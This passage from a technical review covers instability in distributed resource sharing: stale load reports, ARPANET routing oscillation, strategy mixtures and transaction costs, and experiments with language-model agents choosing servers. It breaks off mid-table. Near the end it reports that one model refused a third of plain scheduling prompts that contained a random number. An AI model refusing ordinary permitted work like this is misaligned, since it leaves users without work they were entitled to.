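Out-of-date information also causes problems in load balancing, the division of work among servers. There, each job is usually assigned to a server once, on arrival, and then waits in a queue. Mitzenmacher's *How Useful is Old Information?* considers jobs that arrive at random and need random amounts of processing, when the only information available is what the servers' loads were some time ago. With such old information, the obvious policy of sending each job to the server with the shortest reported queue can be worse than choosing a server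 at random.

For example, suppose that 100 servers are busy 90% of the time and publish their queue lengths once every ten average job durations. About 900 jobs arrive between reports. If they all go to the server with the shortest reported queue, that server receives about 900 jobs in the time it can finish about ten.

Mitzenmacher found that a much simpler rule does well over a wide range of delays. Each job picks two servers at random and goes to the one with the shorter reported queue. This rule also needs less information than the policy it outperforms. Each server is in only 2% of the possible pairs, so the one with the shortest reported queue gets about 18 of the 900 jobs. That is still twice its fair share, which helps to even out the queues, but the jobs can't all go to it at once. In terms of the earlier model, sampling limits how steeply the population can respond.

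A scheduler could instead rely on its reports when they are fresh and spread jobs more evenly as the reports age, but using the age correctly is harder than it looks. *An approximate analysis of load balancing using stale state information* studies a single load balancer that receives queue lengths at regular intervals and sends each customer to the queue it expects to be shortest at that moment. Although this policy allows for the passage of time, its performance also suffers when the reports are stale.

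These remedies assume that someone can control how the jobs or the balancer behave. Klein, Metzler and Bar-Yam (2008), in *Handling Resource Oscillations Through Selective Misinformation*, looked for a remedy that the servers in an open system could apply on their own. They simulated 20 customers and two servers. Each job took 20 units of time to process. Each customer joined the queue it believed was shorter, waited for its job to finish, paused for about 40 units and then sent another job.

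With current information, the two queues stayed close to equal and customers waited 160 units on average, with a standard deviation of 4. When the information was 50 units old, the average was unchanged but the standard deviation rose to 7. At 100 units old, the average rose to 167. While both servers are busy, they finish a job every ten units between them, so each of the 20 customers gets a turn every 200 units. Each customer pauses for 40 of those units, which leaves an average wait of 160. The average rises only when the queues swing far enough to leave a server idle.

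Klein and colleagues then had each server refuse new requests at random, with a probability proportional to its load. Refused customers went to the other server. At the longest delay, this brought the average wait back down to 161. However, customers had to resend about a third of their requests, and when information was current, the refusals made waiting times more variable. The servers could avoid most of these problems by checking their own recent loads for regular oscillation and refusing requests only when they found it. They could also distinguish the effect of delay from a general rise and fall in demand, because delay makes one server busy while the other is quiet, whereas changes in demand affect both together.

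Random refusals helped more in a second version, where each server offered 15 places of decreasing quality, like seats in a cinema. A delay of 100 units reduced the average quality customers received from 9.6 to 7.6, and random refusals restored it to 9.6. But customers then had to resend about two thirds of their requests, and they completed about 9% fewer jobs.

Servers could also mislead customers about how busy they are. *Efficiency through disinformation* compares false reports with refusals in a similar two-server model, and finds that both can reduce oscillation but also increase random fluctuation and make the system slower to adapt. Like inaccurate estimates, they work by making customers' choices depend less on the servers' true loads, so customers also respond less when those loads change.

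### Oscillation in the ARPANET

Engineers saw delay-driven oscillation in a working network in the 1980s. The ARPANET, the American research network that preceded the internet, had no central controller, so each switching computer chose its own routes. From 1979 the computers based these choices on each other's reports of the average time packets had taken to cross each link during the previous ten seconds.

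Khanna and Zinky (1989), in *The Revised ARPANET Routing Metric*, explain why routing by measured delay worked in light traffic and failed in heavy traffic. On a quiet network, rerouting some traffic hardly changes the delay on a link, so the last measurement predicts the next one well. On a busy network, queues cause much of the delay, and their length depends on where all the routers send traffic after receiving the last measurement.

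In their example, two identical links, A and B, join two regions. If most traffic is on A, packets queue there and A's reported cost rises. All the computers then switch to B, B's reported cost rises, and the traffic moves back. Only half the capacity between the regions is in use at any time. The swings also generated more routing reports, which used up capacity and made the computers recalculate their routes more often.

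Two features of the ARPANET made the response especially sharp. The reported cost of a busy link could be 20 times that of an idle link of the same speed, which was enough to drive away all its traffic. The computers also gave route updates high priority, so they updated their routes almost simultaneously, like agents that decide in rounds.

Like the chain of spring-linked weights in the first section, the old system could withstand small disturbances but not large ones. In Khanna and Zinky's model of a link under heavy load, link costs that started near the equilibrium moved towards it, but those that started further away swung between the extremes. A new link coming into service could disturb the system enough to start these swings.

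In July 1987 engineers changed how the computers calculated the reported cost. They kept the simultaneous updates because staggering them would have meant redesigning how the network forwarded packets. For a standard link on land, the cost now stayed constant until the link was half full, and could rise to at most three times its minimum. Between reports, it could change by only slightly more than half that minimum. New links started at their highest cost so that traffic moved onto them gradually. In the model, a link facing traffic equal to 75% of its capacity lost over 90% of that traffic under the old rule and less than 30% under the new one.

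The new rule also averaged each estimate of a link's use with earlier ones. *Collective Behavior of Distributed Systems in Manufacturing Environments* (Nasiff-Hadad, Yen and colleagues, 2004) extends Huberman and Hogg's model to many agents and resources and proposes a similar remedy. Its exponential filter gives recent information more weight than old but never relies on the latest value alone.

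Averaging the data can make the system more stable, but averaging over too short a time could make it less stable. In the two-resource example with σ at 0.25, suppose agents see a smoothed share, in which the weight of past values declines exponentially. If the smoothing time is 0.2 of the mean time between decisions, the critical delay falls from 0.57 to 0.50, because the smoothing adds a lag of its own and hardly reduces the swings. A smoothing time of 1 raises the critical delay to 0.74, and a smoothing time of 5 raises it to 2.5.

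Between May and August 1987, the ARPANET's average round trip at peak hours fell from 635 to 339 milliseconds, although traffic rose by 13%. The network also dropped far fewer packets. Khanna and Zinky attribute part of the speedup to a change in who was communicating, since the shortest available paths were 18% shorter in August. They credit most of it to the new rule, which seems reasonable because the routes packets took also became closer in length to the shortest ones available.

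The revised network could still oscillate, but within limits that left some traffic on every link. It worked best with many small flows, because some could move while others stayed. All the traffic from one computer to another followed a single route at any moment, so adjusting the reported costs could not divide one very large flow between two links.

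## How a mixture of strategies restores stability

The remedies in the previous section make agents respond less sharply or less often. In *Controlling chaos in distributed systems* (1991), Hogg and Huberman instead let agents change their strategy for choosing a resource, as well as the resource they use. Strategies with higher payoffs gain users at the expense of the others. A nearly uniform population then becomes diverse, and its chaotic behavior settles into a steady state.

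A strategy in this model is a way of using information to choose a resource. The simplest strategies differ only in how old their information is. In the office, for example, some jobs might check the current load on both servers, while others read a status page that is a minute old.

### How agents switch strategies

Agents reconsider their resource at the rate α, as before. At separate random moments they also reconsider their strategy, at an average rate γ, the strategy switching rate. An agent that does so picks strategy s with probability:

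η_s = (total payoff of the agents using s) / (total payoff of all agents)

The chance that an agent picks a strategy when it reconsiders therefore depends on how many agents use that strategy and how well they do. If 20% of agents use a strategy and earn 10% more than average, an agent that reconsiders picks it 22% of the time.

Agents could follow this rule without a central record or an understanding of the whole system. Each agent would pick another at random, with probability proportional to that agent's payoff, and copy its strategy. Youssefmir and Huberman suggest that agents might watch a few others in this way, or keep their own records of how well each strategy has done. But copying depends on honest information about what other agents earn, which competing owners may have reasons to hide.

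Two equations describe the result for a large population choosing between two resources:

df/dt = −α[f − Σ f_s ρ(f(t − τ_s))]

df_s/dt = −γ(f_s − η_s)

Here f is the share of agents on resource 1, f_s is the share using strategy s, and τ_s is the age of the information that strategy s uses. The sum runs over all the strategies. The equation for f is the delayed equation from the previous section, with an average over strategies in place of a single choice probability. In the equation for f_s, a strategy's share grows when the probability that agents pick it is higher than its current share.

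Since η_s is f_s times the average payoff of the strategy's users divided by the average payoff of everyone, the equation for f_s can also be written as:

df_s/dt = γf_s(G_s/G − 1)

G_s is the average payoff of the agents using s, and G is the average for the whole population. Biologists call this the replicator equation, a standard model of natural selection. A strategy that earns more than average increases its share of the population exponentially, but the growth can start slowly. With γ at 1, a strategy that begins with 0.01% of the population and earns 10% more than average takes about 70 units of time to reach 10%.

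A strategy that nobody uses can't grow at all, because nobody earns anything with it. The procedure can only select among ways of deciding that some agents already have, so it can do nothing for a population of exact copies. (The next section covers experiments on how much language models differ in their decisions.)

### Why old information can help

The run in the previous section that began chaotically and then settled comes from Youssefmir and Huberman's solution of these equations with α and γ both set to 1. The agents had 100 strategies, with delays evenly spaced from 5 to 45 times the mean decision time, and 99% of the agents started with the shortest delay.

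The run settled, which is surprising because the agents could only switch between old and older information. Each of the 100 delays is far above the critical delay of 0.57, so the system would be unstable if all the agents used the same one.

Part of the explanation is that the swings in load repeat. Suppose the load on resource 1 rises and falls every 12 units of time. An agent whose information is 12 units old then sees a load equal to the current one, because the load was at the same point in its cycle 12 units ago. This agent chooses better and earns more than one whose information is five units old, so others copy it.

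Agents with different delays can also cancel each other's reactions. If half of the agents in the same swing have information that is 5 units old and the other half have information that is 11 units old, the two groups are half a cycle apart, so one sees a peak while the other sees a trough. As some agents leave resource 1, others join it, and nothing sustains the swing.

However, two delays can cancel only swings of certain lengths. The same population would still be unstable, because a slower swing of about 18 units could grow. The six units between the two groups' reactions are only a third of that cycle, so the reactions partly reinforce each other. A wider range of delays leaves fewer swings that can sustain themselves.

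The condition for stability shows how this works for any fixed mix. As in the previous section, let a small disturbance change as e^(λt). Each strategy's users respond to it after their own delay, which gives:

λ + α − αΣ f_s ρ′_s e^(−λτ_s) = 0

ρ′_s is the slope of the choice probability for users of strategy s at equilibrium. With a single strategy, this becomes the single-delay condition. With many, the exponential terms can point in different directions and partly cancel.

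For example, suppose equal numbers of agents use each of the 100 delays. The slope in the two-resource example is −3.41, and the swing most able to sustain itself lasts about 52 units. Because the agents' information varies in age, it averages out to only about 26% of the true movement in that swing. The population then responds as though its slope were about −0.9, which is just flat enough for the swing to fade. This is a direct calculation from the payoffs, not a published result. The system would be stable even though the agents' information would be 25 units old on average, five times as old as at the start of the run.

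The published run ended in one stable mix, but other starting points can lead to others. All of them leave the equilibrium at 0.70, so the average payoff is the same as with no delay.

*Controlling chaos in distributed systems* describes how a system moves from chaos to the steady state through a series of bifurcations, which are changes in the kind of motion the system settles into. It also calculates the boundaries of the stable region and the minimum diversity a population needs to be stable.

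In *Controlling Chaos in a Hogg-Huberman Model of a Manufacturing System*, Ushio and Motonaka (1998) tested the procedure on a simulated factory where two types of part competed for two machines. Without the rewards, the model, which ran in discrete time steps, became chaotic through period doubling, in which a repeating cycle keeps doubling in length until it no longer repeats. The rewards stabilised the factory's optimal state.

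### How much current information is enough

If some agents do have current information, a simple calculation shows how many of them are enough. Let p be their share of the population, and suppose that all strategies have the same negative slope, with size |ρ′|. Agents with current information have a delay of zero, so their exponential term is always 1. The stability condition becomes:

λ + α(1 + |ρ′|p) = −α|ρ′| Σ f_s e^(−λτ_s)

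The sum now covers only the agents with old information. For a disturbance to persist or grow, λ must have a real part of zero or more. The left side then has a size of at least α(1 + |ρ′|p). The right side can't be larger than α|ρ′|(1 − p), whatever the delays are, because none of the exponentials is larger than 1. The two sides can't be equal if the smallest possible left side is larger than the largest possible right side, which happens when:

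p > ½(1 − 1/|ρ′|)

With a slope of −3.41, the minimum share of agents that need current information is about 35%. At 36%, every small disturbance fades, even if the other 64% use information that is hours or days old. The agents with current information correct an imbalance soon enough to outweigh the late reactions of the others.

The required share rises with the slope but never exceeds one half. In the two-resource example, it is 19% when σ is 0.5 and 44% when σ is 0.1. For the office, where σ is 0.25, it is about 39%. So if 40 of the 100 jobs asked the servers directly, the rest could use a status page of any age. This would take far fewer messages than keeping all 100 jobs up to date.

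This share is sufficient but not always necessary. The table shows the longest delay the other agents could have if they all had the same delay.

| Agents with current information | Longest stable delay for the others, in mean times between decisions |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.57 |
| 10% | 0.73 |
| 20% | 1.04 |
| 30% | 2.0 |
| 35% | 9.4 |
| 36% or more | any |

The first few agents with current information make little difference, and most of the benefit comes just below the share needed for stability. That share can be smaller when the other agents' information varies in age. For example, if the others are evenly divided between delays of 3 and 5, the system is stable once about 25% of agents have current information. With an even mix of the 100 delays from 5 to 45, the system is stable even if no agents have current information.

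The calculation applies to small disturbances around a fixed mix. It doesn't guarantee recovery from a large shock or show that the mix will stay the same.

### Why bursts of instability return

The rewards that bring the system to equilibrium no longer favor any strategy once it gets there. When the share on resource 1 stays at 0.70, information 5 units old and information 45 units old both show 0.70. The agents using each strategy therefore split 70–30 between the resources and earn the same on average, so η_s equals f_s for every strategy. Youssefmir and Huberman call this neutral adaptability.

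This is why the strategy mix drifts. If a few more agents happen to copy one strategy than leave it, nothing reverses the change. This resembles neutral drift in genetics, where gene variants that don't affect survival become more or less common by chance.

The size of the drift follows from the switching rule. In a population of n agents, the variance of a strategy's share p grows by about 2γp(1 − p)/n per unit of time. Suppose half of 2,000 agents have current information. With γ at 0.2, their share will typically have drifted by 10 percentage points, up or down, after about 200 units of time. With γ at 0.01, the same drift takes about 4,000 units.

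Some of these movements take the mix out of the stable region. The load then begins to swing, and the age of an agent's information matters again. Agents with better-timed information earn more and attract users, until the mix is stable and the swings die away. The system returns to the same load but usually with a different mix, and the drift starts again.

Youssefmir and Huberman traced one such episode in their three-strategy simulation, whose 2,000 agents used delays of 0, 3 and 5. They included a delay of zero to ensure that some mixes would be stable. With three strategies, any two shares determine the third, so they could show every possible mix on a two-dimensional plot and mark the stable region, which was fairly large. Over 1,800 units of time, the mix wandered through the stable region without any preferred direction, crossed the boundary, and came back during the burst that followed.

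In the larger simulation, with 5,000 agents and 100 delays, 80% of the agents started at a delay of 5, and agents could not leave a strategy that had fewer than five users. This rule kept rare strategies available. Without it, drift in a finite population could remove a strategy, and the rewards could never bring it back. The rule reserves five agents for each of the 100 strategies, which is only 10% of the population.

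A larger population delays the bursts. With ten times as many agents, the strategy mix takes about ten times as long to drift a given distance, whereas the time a population stays in a metastable state grows exponentially with population size. The two times grow differently because small movements of the strategy mix add up, while a metastable state pushes the population back after each small movement.

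An operator who watches only the servers may get little warning of instability, because the average load is the same throughout the stable region. Near the boundary, though, small disturbances fade more slowly, so the ordinary variation in the load becomes larger and lasts longer. Monitoring the mix of strategies would be safer, if the agents report how they decide.

### Choosing how fast agents switch

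The three-strategy simulations used two switching rates, γ = 0.2 and γ = 0.01. Bursts were more frequent but shorter at the higher rate. The switching rate affects both the drift that causes a burst and the selection that ends it. If agents with current information earn 10% more than average during a burst, their number at first doubles in about 35 units of time when γ is 0.2 and in about 700 units when γ is 0.01.

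These effects should roughly cancel in the long run. As long as agents change strategies much more slowly than they change resources, a lower γ mostly slows the process down, so the system would spend about the same fraction of its time in bursts at either rate. The better rate therefore depends on what the system is used for. An office, for example, could probably tolerate frequent short slowdowns more easily than one that lasts all afternoon.

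Setting γ to zero once the mix is stable would end the drift. But Youssefmir and Huberman point out that a frozen mix may not stay stable if the payoffs change. A change in the agents could have the same effect. Suppose 40% of agents have current information when someone stops the switching, and an upgrade then reduces their errors from 0.25 to 0.1. The share needed to guarantee stability rises to 44%, so better estimates could make the system oscillate, and the mix could not adjust because agents no longer switch.

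Another option is to add some random choice, for example by having agents pick a strategy completely at random with probability β and follow the rewards the rest of the time. This pulls the mix towards equal shares for all strategies. Youssefmir and Huberman warn that the randomness makes bursts more likely if the equal mix is unstable.

The warning suggests preventing bursts by choosing the available strategies so that the equal mix is stable. With delays of 0, 3 and 5, a third of the agents in the equal mix would have current information, comfortably more than the 25% that stability requires there. In a population of 2,000 in which one switch in ten is random, that share would typically stay within about three percentage points of a third. Random switching barely reduces earnings at equilibrium because all the strategies earn the same. It would slow the agents' response only when one strategy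 was clearly better.

This assumes that current information is free. If collecting it reduces an agent's payoff, the drift is no longer neutral, because at equilibrium the information brings no benefit to offset the loss. Suppose the reduction is 1%. With γ at 0.2, the share of agents collecting current information would fall from 50% to 35% in about 300 units of time, even without chance events. It would keep falling until the swings in load made current information worth collecting. The economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued similarly in 1980 that if prices in financial markets already reflect everything investors know, no investor has a reason to pay for information. A designer could deal with this by subsidising the agents that check the servers, or by requiring some agents to do so.

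The bursts need not lower the average payoff much. As a rough guide, the repeating cycle in the previous section, where all agents reconsidered in rounds, gave an average payoff of 5.2 instead of 6.23. If payoffs fell that far during bursts and bursts took up a tenth of the time, the overall loss would be less than 2%. But in a system that must never overload a server, the worst moment matters more than the average payoff.

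Youssefmir and Huberman also speculate that drifting strategies could explain why stock returns and exchange rates alternate between calm and turbulent periods, but they note that the turbulence in currencies during high inflation may come from outside shocks that the market amplifies. Their simulations show that bursts can occur without any outside cause. Similar patterns in market data are only weak evidence for the same mechanism, since several other mechanisms could produce them.

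### When strategies are preferences

Agents can also differ in which resource they prefer. In another simulation, Youssefmir and Huberman gave 5,000 agents the same delay of 10 and let them switch, as before, among 20 strategies. Each strategy added a fixed bias, between −1 and 1, to the apparent advantage of resource 1.

Here the equations lead to a state in which both resources give the same payoff. If resource 1 gave a higher payoff, agents that preferred it would do better, and their preference would spread until the advantage disappeared. In the two-resource example, the payoffs are equal when the agents split 75–25 between the resources, and this split also gives the highest average payoff. Selection among preferences therefore removes the small loss that agents' errors usually cause.

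Suppose three quarters of the agents have a bias of 1 towards resource 1 and the rest have an equal bias towards resource 2. A bias of 1 is large compared with an error of 0.25, so when the payoffs are equal, nearly all the agents choose the resource they prefer and the split is very close to 75–25. A small change in load hardly affects anyone's choice. The slope for the population is therefore only about −0.08, and the split is stable at any delay.

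Such a population is stable because it barely reacts. If resource 1 became slightly worse, most agents using it would stay, and the load would shift only as agents gave up their preference for that resource. The speed of adjustment would depend on the switching rate γ rather than the faster rate α.

The mix of preferences can still drift, and the simulation produced bursts here too. Drift may also shift the balance between the resources, because the load can depend on the mix of preferences, whereas it is the same for every mix of delays.

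### Fixed preferences and switching costs

The 1989 finding that populations with differing needs are more stable suggests that a designer could build in differences instead of waiting for selection to produce them. Thomas and Sycara (1998), in *Heterogeneity, stability, and efficiency in distributed systems*, compared two ways of doing this. Both adjust the payoffs that agents expect, either by giving agents different preferences between the resources or by giving them different transaction costs, which make some agents more reluctant than others to switch resources.

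Thomas and Sycara proved that, for an infinitely large population, adding differing preferences moves the equilibrium, so that performance is always below the best possible. This is compatible with the equal payoffs in Youssefmir and Huberman's version if the preferences in the proof stay fixed, because switching between preferences equalises the payoffs.

The loss from fixed preferences can be small. Suppose the agents in the two-resource example have the stabilising preferences from the previous section, with a standard deviation of 1. With σ at 0.25, the equilibrium share of agents on resource 1 falls from 70% to 64%, and the average payoff falls from 6.23 to 6.16. A loss of about 1% is worth accepting to end large oscillations. It is still a real loss if the designer invented the preferences, because the agents then gain nothing by following them.

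Transaction costs avoid this loss in theory. Thomas and Sycara proved that these costs leave the equilibrium where it was and that an infinitely large population always converges to it. They did so by showing that each step is a contraction mapping, which means it brings any two states closer together by at least a fixed proportion. Repeating such a step leads to the same final state from any start, so the population returns to equilibrium even after a large disturbance.

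The office example shows why costs help. Suppose that all 100 jobs judge the servers perfectly but reconsider at the same moment, with 70 jobs on server A. Without costs, all 70 would move to B, then all 100 would move to A, and so on. Now suppose that each job, every time it reconsiders, draws a random moving cost between 0 and 2 units of speed, and moves only if the other server is faster by more than that cost. B is faster by 0.48 units, so about 24% of the jobs on A move, leaving 53. A is now faster by 0.27 units, so six or seven jobs move back, and after two rounds the split is about 60–40.

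When the two servers are equally fast, nobody has a reason to accept even a small cost, so the equilibrium stays in place. The range of costs must be wide enough to stop the oscillation but narrow enough that the office still responds quickly when a server fails. If the costs in the office went up to only half a unit, nearly all the jobs would still move together, and the swings would continue. If they went up to 20 units, a small imbalance would take about five rounds to halve.

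In simulations, Thomas and Sycara found that transaction costs produced stability with nearly optimal payoffs under certain conditions. The costs can be fictional, just a number in each agent's program that makes it less likely to move a job. If moving a job actually uses time or network capacity, each move also reduces the payoff.

Together, agents with differing costs behave like an algorithm that searches for the point where the difference in payoffs is zero. In a companion paper, *Heterogeneity, Root-finding, and Decentralization* (1998), Thomas and Sycara used this idea to imitate two centralized algorithms with independent agents. One was Newton's method, which uses the slope of a function to estimate where it reaches zero. The other was Gallager's algorithm for sending several flows of traffic through a shared network. The agents responded differently to the same payoff signals, without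 communicating or negotiating, and their results were comparable to those of the original algorithms.

This approach requires more from the designer than the Hogg-Huberman procedure does. The designer has to know roughly how strongly payoffs change with load to choose a suitable range of costs. Owners also have to accept that their agents will sometimes stay on the slower server. In an open system, an owner could set a program's cost to zero so that it always moves first.

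### Averaging within each agent

Nasiff-Hadad and colleagues propose a smoothing filter that gives every agent the same rule, so it doesn't rely on diversity. They also propose averaging the payoff functions of the resources that agents share, and report that this produces a stable response and converges reasonably quickly. Their model extends from two agents and two resources to any equal number of each.

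Smoothing the load doesn't change the equilibrium, because the average of a constant reading is the same constant, but it makes the system slower to recover from disturbances. In the two-resource example with σ at 0.25 and no delay, a small disturbance fades at 4.4 times the re-evaluation rate without smoothing. With a smoothing time of five mean decision times, it fades at only 0.6 times the re-evaluation rate. Smoothing therefore reduces performance whenever conditions change, even if the agents' information is up to date.

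Smoothing and mixing are closely related mathematically. Suppose that every agent averages readings of the load from 100 different times, between 5 and 45 units ago. For small disturbances, the stability condition is exactly the same as for a population in which one hundredth of the agents use each of those delays, because the equation is the same whether the averaging takes place inside each agent or across the population.

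Agents that all apply the same average have no strategy mix to drift, so they don't produce later bursts of this kind. But someone has to choose the weights, and choose new ones if the payoffs change. The Hogg-Huberman procedure finds workable weights by itself and can adjust them, but this also lets the mix drift, which causes occasional bursts.

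## What happens when agents decide alike

A mixture of strategies steadies a system because some agents leave a resource while others join it. Agents that run the same program on the same information can all pick the same resource in the same round and overload it, even if their information is up to date. This problem, called herding, matters more now that a few companies' language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, make decisions for large numbers of agents.

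### Linked choices and swings in demand

Suppose four agents each request a resource half of the time, and the resource can serve two at once. If each agent tosses its own coin to decide, three or more request the resource in 5 of the 16 equally likely outcomes, or 31% of rounds. If all four follow a single coin, they all request it in half of the rounds and leave it idle in the other half. Average demand is two either way, but the single coin causes more frequent and larger overloads.

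Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, give the general formula. If each of N agents requests the resource with probability p, and r is the correlation between any two agents' choices, then:

variance of demand = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

The correlation is 0 if the agents decide independently and 1 if they always do the same thing. For the four agents, the variance is 1 if each flips its own coin and 4 if they all follow a single coin.

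Because N − 1 multiplies r, even a weak correlation matters in a large population. Suppose that each of the 100 office jobs chooses server A with probability 0.6. If they choose independently, the number on A typically varies by about five on either side of 60. A correlation of only 0.1 raises this to about 16. With 10,000 jobs, independent choices would typically keep A's share within about half a percentage point of 60%, but with a correlation of 0.1 it would vary by about 15 points on either side. Huberman and Hogg's equation leaves out this correlation. It gives each agent its own error, and these errors average out as the population grows, unlike an error that every agent shares.

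Correlation can also be slightly negative. If the four agents take turns in pairs, exactly two request the resource every time, and the average correlation is −1/3. To do this, the agents need a rota, a scheduler or some way to see what the others are doing, because independent coin tosses can't produce a negative correlation.

Crowding can occur even when agents' choices are uncorrelated. If each of 100 office jobs independently chose server A 95% of the time, about 95 jobs would be there, and that number would hardly vary. An experiment on herding therefore has to distinguish correlated choices from simple excess demand.

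### El Farol and the minority game

The economist W. Brian Arthur posed the best-known version of the problem in 1994. El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe, is enjoyable on a given night only if no more than about 60% of its potential customers come. People decide separately whether to go and know only past attendance. Polenakis, Kastampolidou and Andronikos (2026), in *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design*, explain why no forecasting rule can work if everyone uses it. When the rule predicts a quiet night, everyone goes and the bar is packed, and when it predicts a crowd, nobody goes.

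Arthur gave each simulated customer several simple rules for predicting attendance, such as expecting the same number as last week. Each customer followed whichever of its rules had recently been most accurate. Attendance stayed close to the threshold on average but kept fluctuating. Polenakis and colleagues credit the variety of rules with keeping the population out of inefficient repeating cycles.

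Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang reduced the problem to the minority game in 1997. An odd number of agents choose between two options, and those in the smaller group win. Each agent holds a few strategies, and each strategy is a table that gives a choice for every possible sequence of recent winners. With a memory of two rounds there are four such sequences and only 16 possible tables, so in a large population many agents hold the same ones. Each agent tracks how well each of its strategies would have done and uses the one with the best score.

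Under this scoring, when a strategy takes the lead, every agent that holds it may switch to it in the same round and land in the majority. Wong, Lim and Gao, in *Effects of Diversity on Multi-agent Systems*, spread out these switches by giving the strategies random head starts that differed from agent to agent. The larger the head start of an agent's old strategy, the later the agent switches. Over a wide range, doubling the variance of the head starts halved the variance of demand.

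Unlike the reward-driven mixtures in the previous section, this remedy leaves each agent's strategies unchanged and alters only when the agent switches between them. The head starts made no difference once there were more than about 0.3 possible histories per agent, so with 101 agents they would help only if the agents' memory were four rounds or fewer.

### Two servers and an out-of-date report

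Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, tested whether language-model agents could share two servers after a breakdown. Each of 16 agents had four rounds to finish one job. In each round it could send the job to server A or server B, or wait. Server B could process two jobs a round. Server A was down for the first two rounds and could then process six a round. When a server received too many requests, a lottery decided which ones succeeded, and the rest had to try again. The servers had enough capacity for all 16 jobs, but each agent's instructions mentioned only its own job.

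All the agents read the same status report, which was two rounds old. It was always wrong about server A, showing a capacity of six while A was down and zero once A was working again. The agents ran on GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol from OpenAI, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 from Anthropic, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite from Google, with one model per group.

Sharing figures could lead the agents to make the same choices even without a breakdown. In a version where A worked throughout, Luna's agents saw how many requests each server had received and served in the previous round. In all 12 groups, all 16 agents went to A, the ten that were rejected all went to B, and the eight that were rejected there all went back to A. Without the figures, rejected agents mostly tried A again, and the jobs finished sooner. After a breakdown, though, the figures could help, because agents could see from them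 that a request to A had succeeded.

One agent had to try A before the others could learn that it had recovered. Agents rarely did so until Ezaki and colleagues added 69 words explaining that A might start out unavailable, could recover once, and would then stay up. The text gave no recovery time and did not suggest trying A. In one set-up, the share of Luna's jobs that missed the deadline fell from 61% to 7% with this text, and to 52% with a reminder of similar length that only repeated rules the agents already had.

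In a more controlled version, the researchers sent every job to B for two rounds and let the remaining 12 agents choose freely in the third. Without the description, no agent chose A in 1,152 decisions. With the description and a compact report, only about 1% did. With the description and a report that dated each server's figures separately, 58% of Luna's agents and 99% of Haiku's chose A. Luna's groups then completed 7.5 of the eight jobs possible in that round. Haiku's completed only 6.1, because nearly all its agents went to A and left B idle.

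In the final test, the researchers sent one agent to A and 11 to B in the third round. The job at A succeeded, and nine jobs remained for the last round. The researchers ran that round with and without a record of the success at A. The record raised the share of agents choosing A by 69 percentage points for Luna and 75 for Haiku. The share of the original 16 jobs that missed their deadlines fell from 34% to 14% for Luna and from 30% to 19% for Haiku.

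Both models still wasted capacity. If m agents request A and b request B, the number of jobs completed is:

C = min(m, 6) + min(b, 2)

Here "min" means the smaller of the two numbers. If all nine agents go to A, they complete 6 + 0 = 6 jobs. If seven go to A and two to B, they complete 6 + 2 = 8. All nine of Haiku's agents went to A in all 24 groups that had both the record and the description.

Sending all nine to A is not an equilibrium. An agent there succeeds six times out of nine, while one that moved alone to B would certainly succeed. But the nine agents read the same text and couldn't see each other's choices. An argument for moving to B that persuaded one would probably persuade the rest, and nine requests to B complete only two jobs.

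Agents in this position do best by choosing at random. If each independently picks A with probability 0.74, the group completes 7.40 jobs on average, the most possible when all agents use the same probability. The average is below eight because the number of agents going to each server varies. Self-interested agents would do almost as well if they knew the capacities and the number of competitors. In equilibrium, each would pick A with probability 0.81, and the group would complete 7.29 jobs on average.

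None of the five models reached 7.40 completed jobs after seeing the record. Luna, Haiku, Sol and Opus sent nearly all their requests to A and completed about six jobs. Gemini sent about two thirds of its requests to B, the smaller server, and completed 4.9 jobs. Sol and Opus used more step-by-step reasoning before answering than the other models, but this didn't spread their requests across the servers. Telling Luna and Haiku that nine agents were still competing didn't spread their requests either.

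The benefit of sharing the success also varied. Sol completed 2.1 jobs without the record and 6.0 with it. In the same test, Luna completed slightly fewer jobs with the record than without it, because about half its agents were already trying A. Luna's rate of trying A without the record ranged from 27% to 52% across batches of runs with identical prompts, so a model's response rate on one day is only a rough guide to its rate on another.

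Agents can all choose the same server without loss if it can process every job in the time left. With six jobs left instead of nine, A could process them all. With nine jobs and two rounds left, A could process six and then the other three. Haiku's agents all chose A in both cases and lost nothing. When the researchers instead cut A's capacity to three, Haiku's agents all chose A and completed three jobs out of a possible five.

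### Why different numbers helped

Ezaki and colleagues then added a random number between 0 and 1 to each agent's prompt, with no instruction about how to use it. In one condition all nine agents in a group got the same number, and in the other they got different ones. Both conditions used the same 24 numbers, each shown to nine agents, so the full set of prompts was identical and only the grouping differed. The table shows the average number of jobs completed, out of a possible eight.

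| Model | No number | Same number for the group | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

Sol's results isolate the effect of correlation, because its agents chose A about equally often whether they shared a number (74% of the time) or had different ones (73%). Both rates are almost exactly the best for independent choices. But sharing a number linked the agents' choices, so 17 of the 24 groups sent every request to A, and the other seven sent most of theirs to B, where they completed only two to four jobs.

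Sol seems to have used the number like a coin flip to make its choice. In a related test, its agents never chose B when their number was below 0.7, and chose it in 44 of 66 cases when the number was higher. Giving agents different numbers therefore randomized each one's choice separately, while a shared number pushed the whole group toward the same choice.

Haiku's agents chose A whatever their number was. They split between A and B only under an explicit rule that sent agents with numbers below 0.22 to B and the rest to A. Haiku and Sol both followed this rule exactly and completed 7.46 jobs on average, slightly above 7.40 because of the particular numbers drawn. Opus refused to answer a third of the prompts that contained a number. A designer would have to test which differences in input change a given model's choices.

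Random choice also works less well when there are many small resources. Polenakis and colleagues describe the Kolkata Paise Restaurant problem, in which N people choose among N restaurants and each restaurant can serve only one customer. If two or more people choose the same restaurant, none of them eats. When N is large and everyone chooses at random, only about 37% get a meal. For the nine jobs, a scheduler that assigned seven to A and two to B would complete all eight every time.

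### A warning that everyone reads

Telling agents to think about one another can make herding worse. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 agents running on GPT-5.4 mini chose between two identical roads every day. A trip took 20 minutes plus 80 minutes multiplied by the share of drivers on that road, so an even split gave everyone a 60-minute trip. The researchers varied the message that all the agents received each morning.

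| Message | Average trip (minutes) | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|
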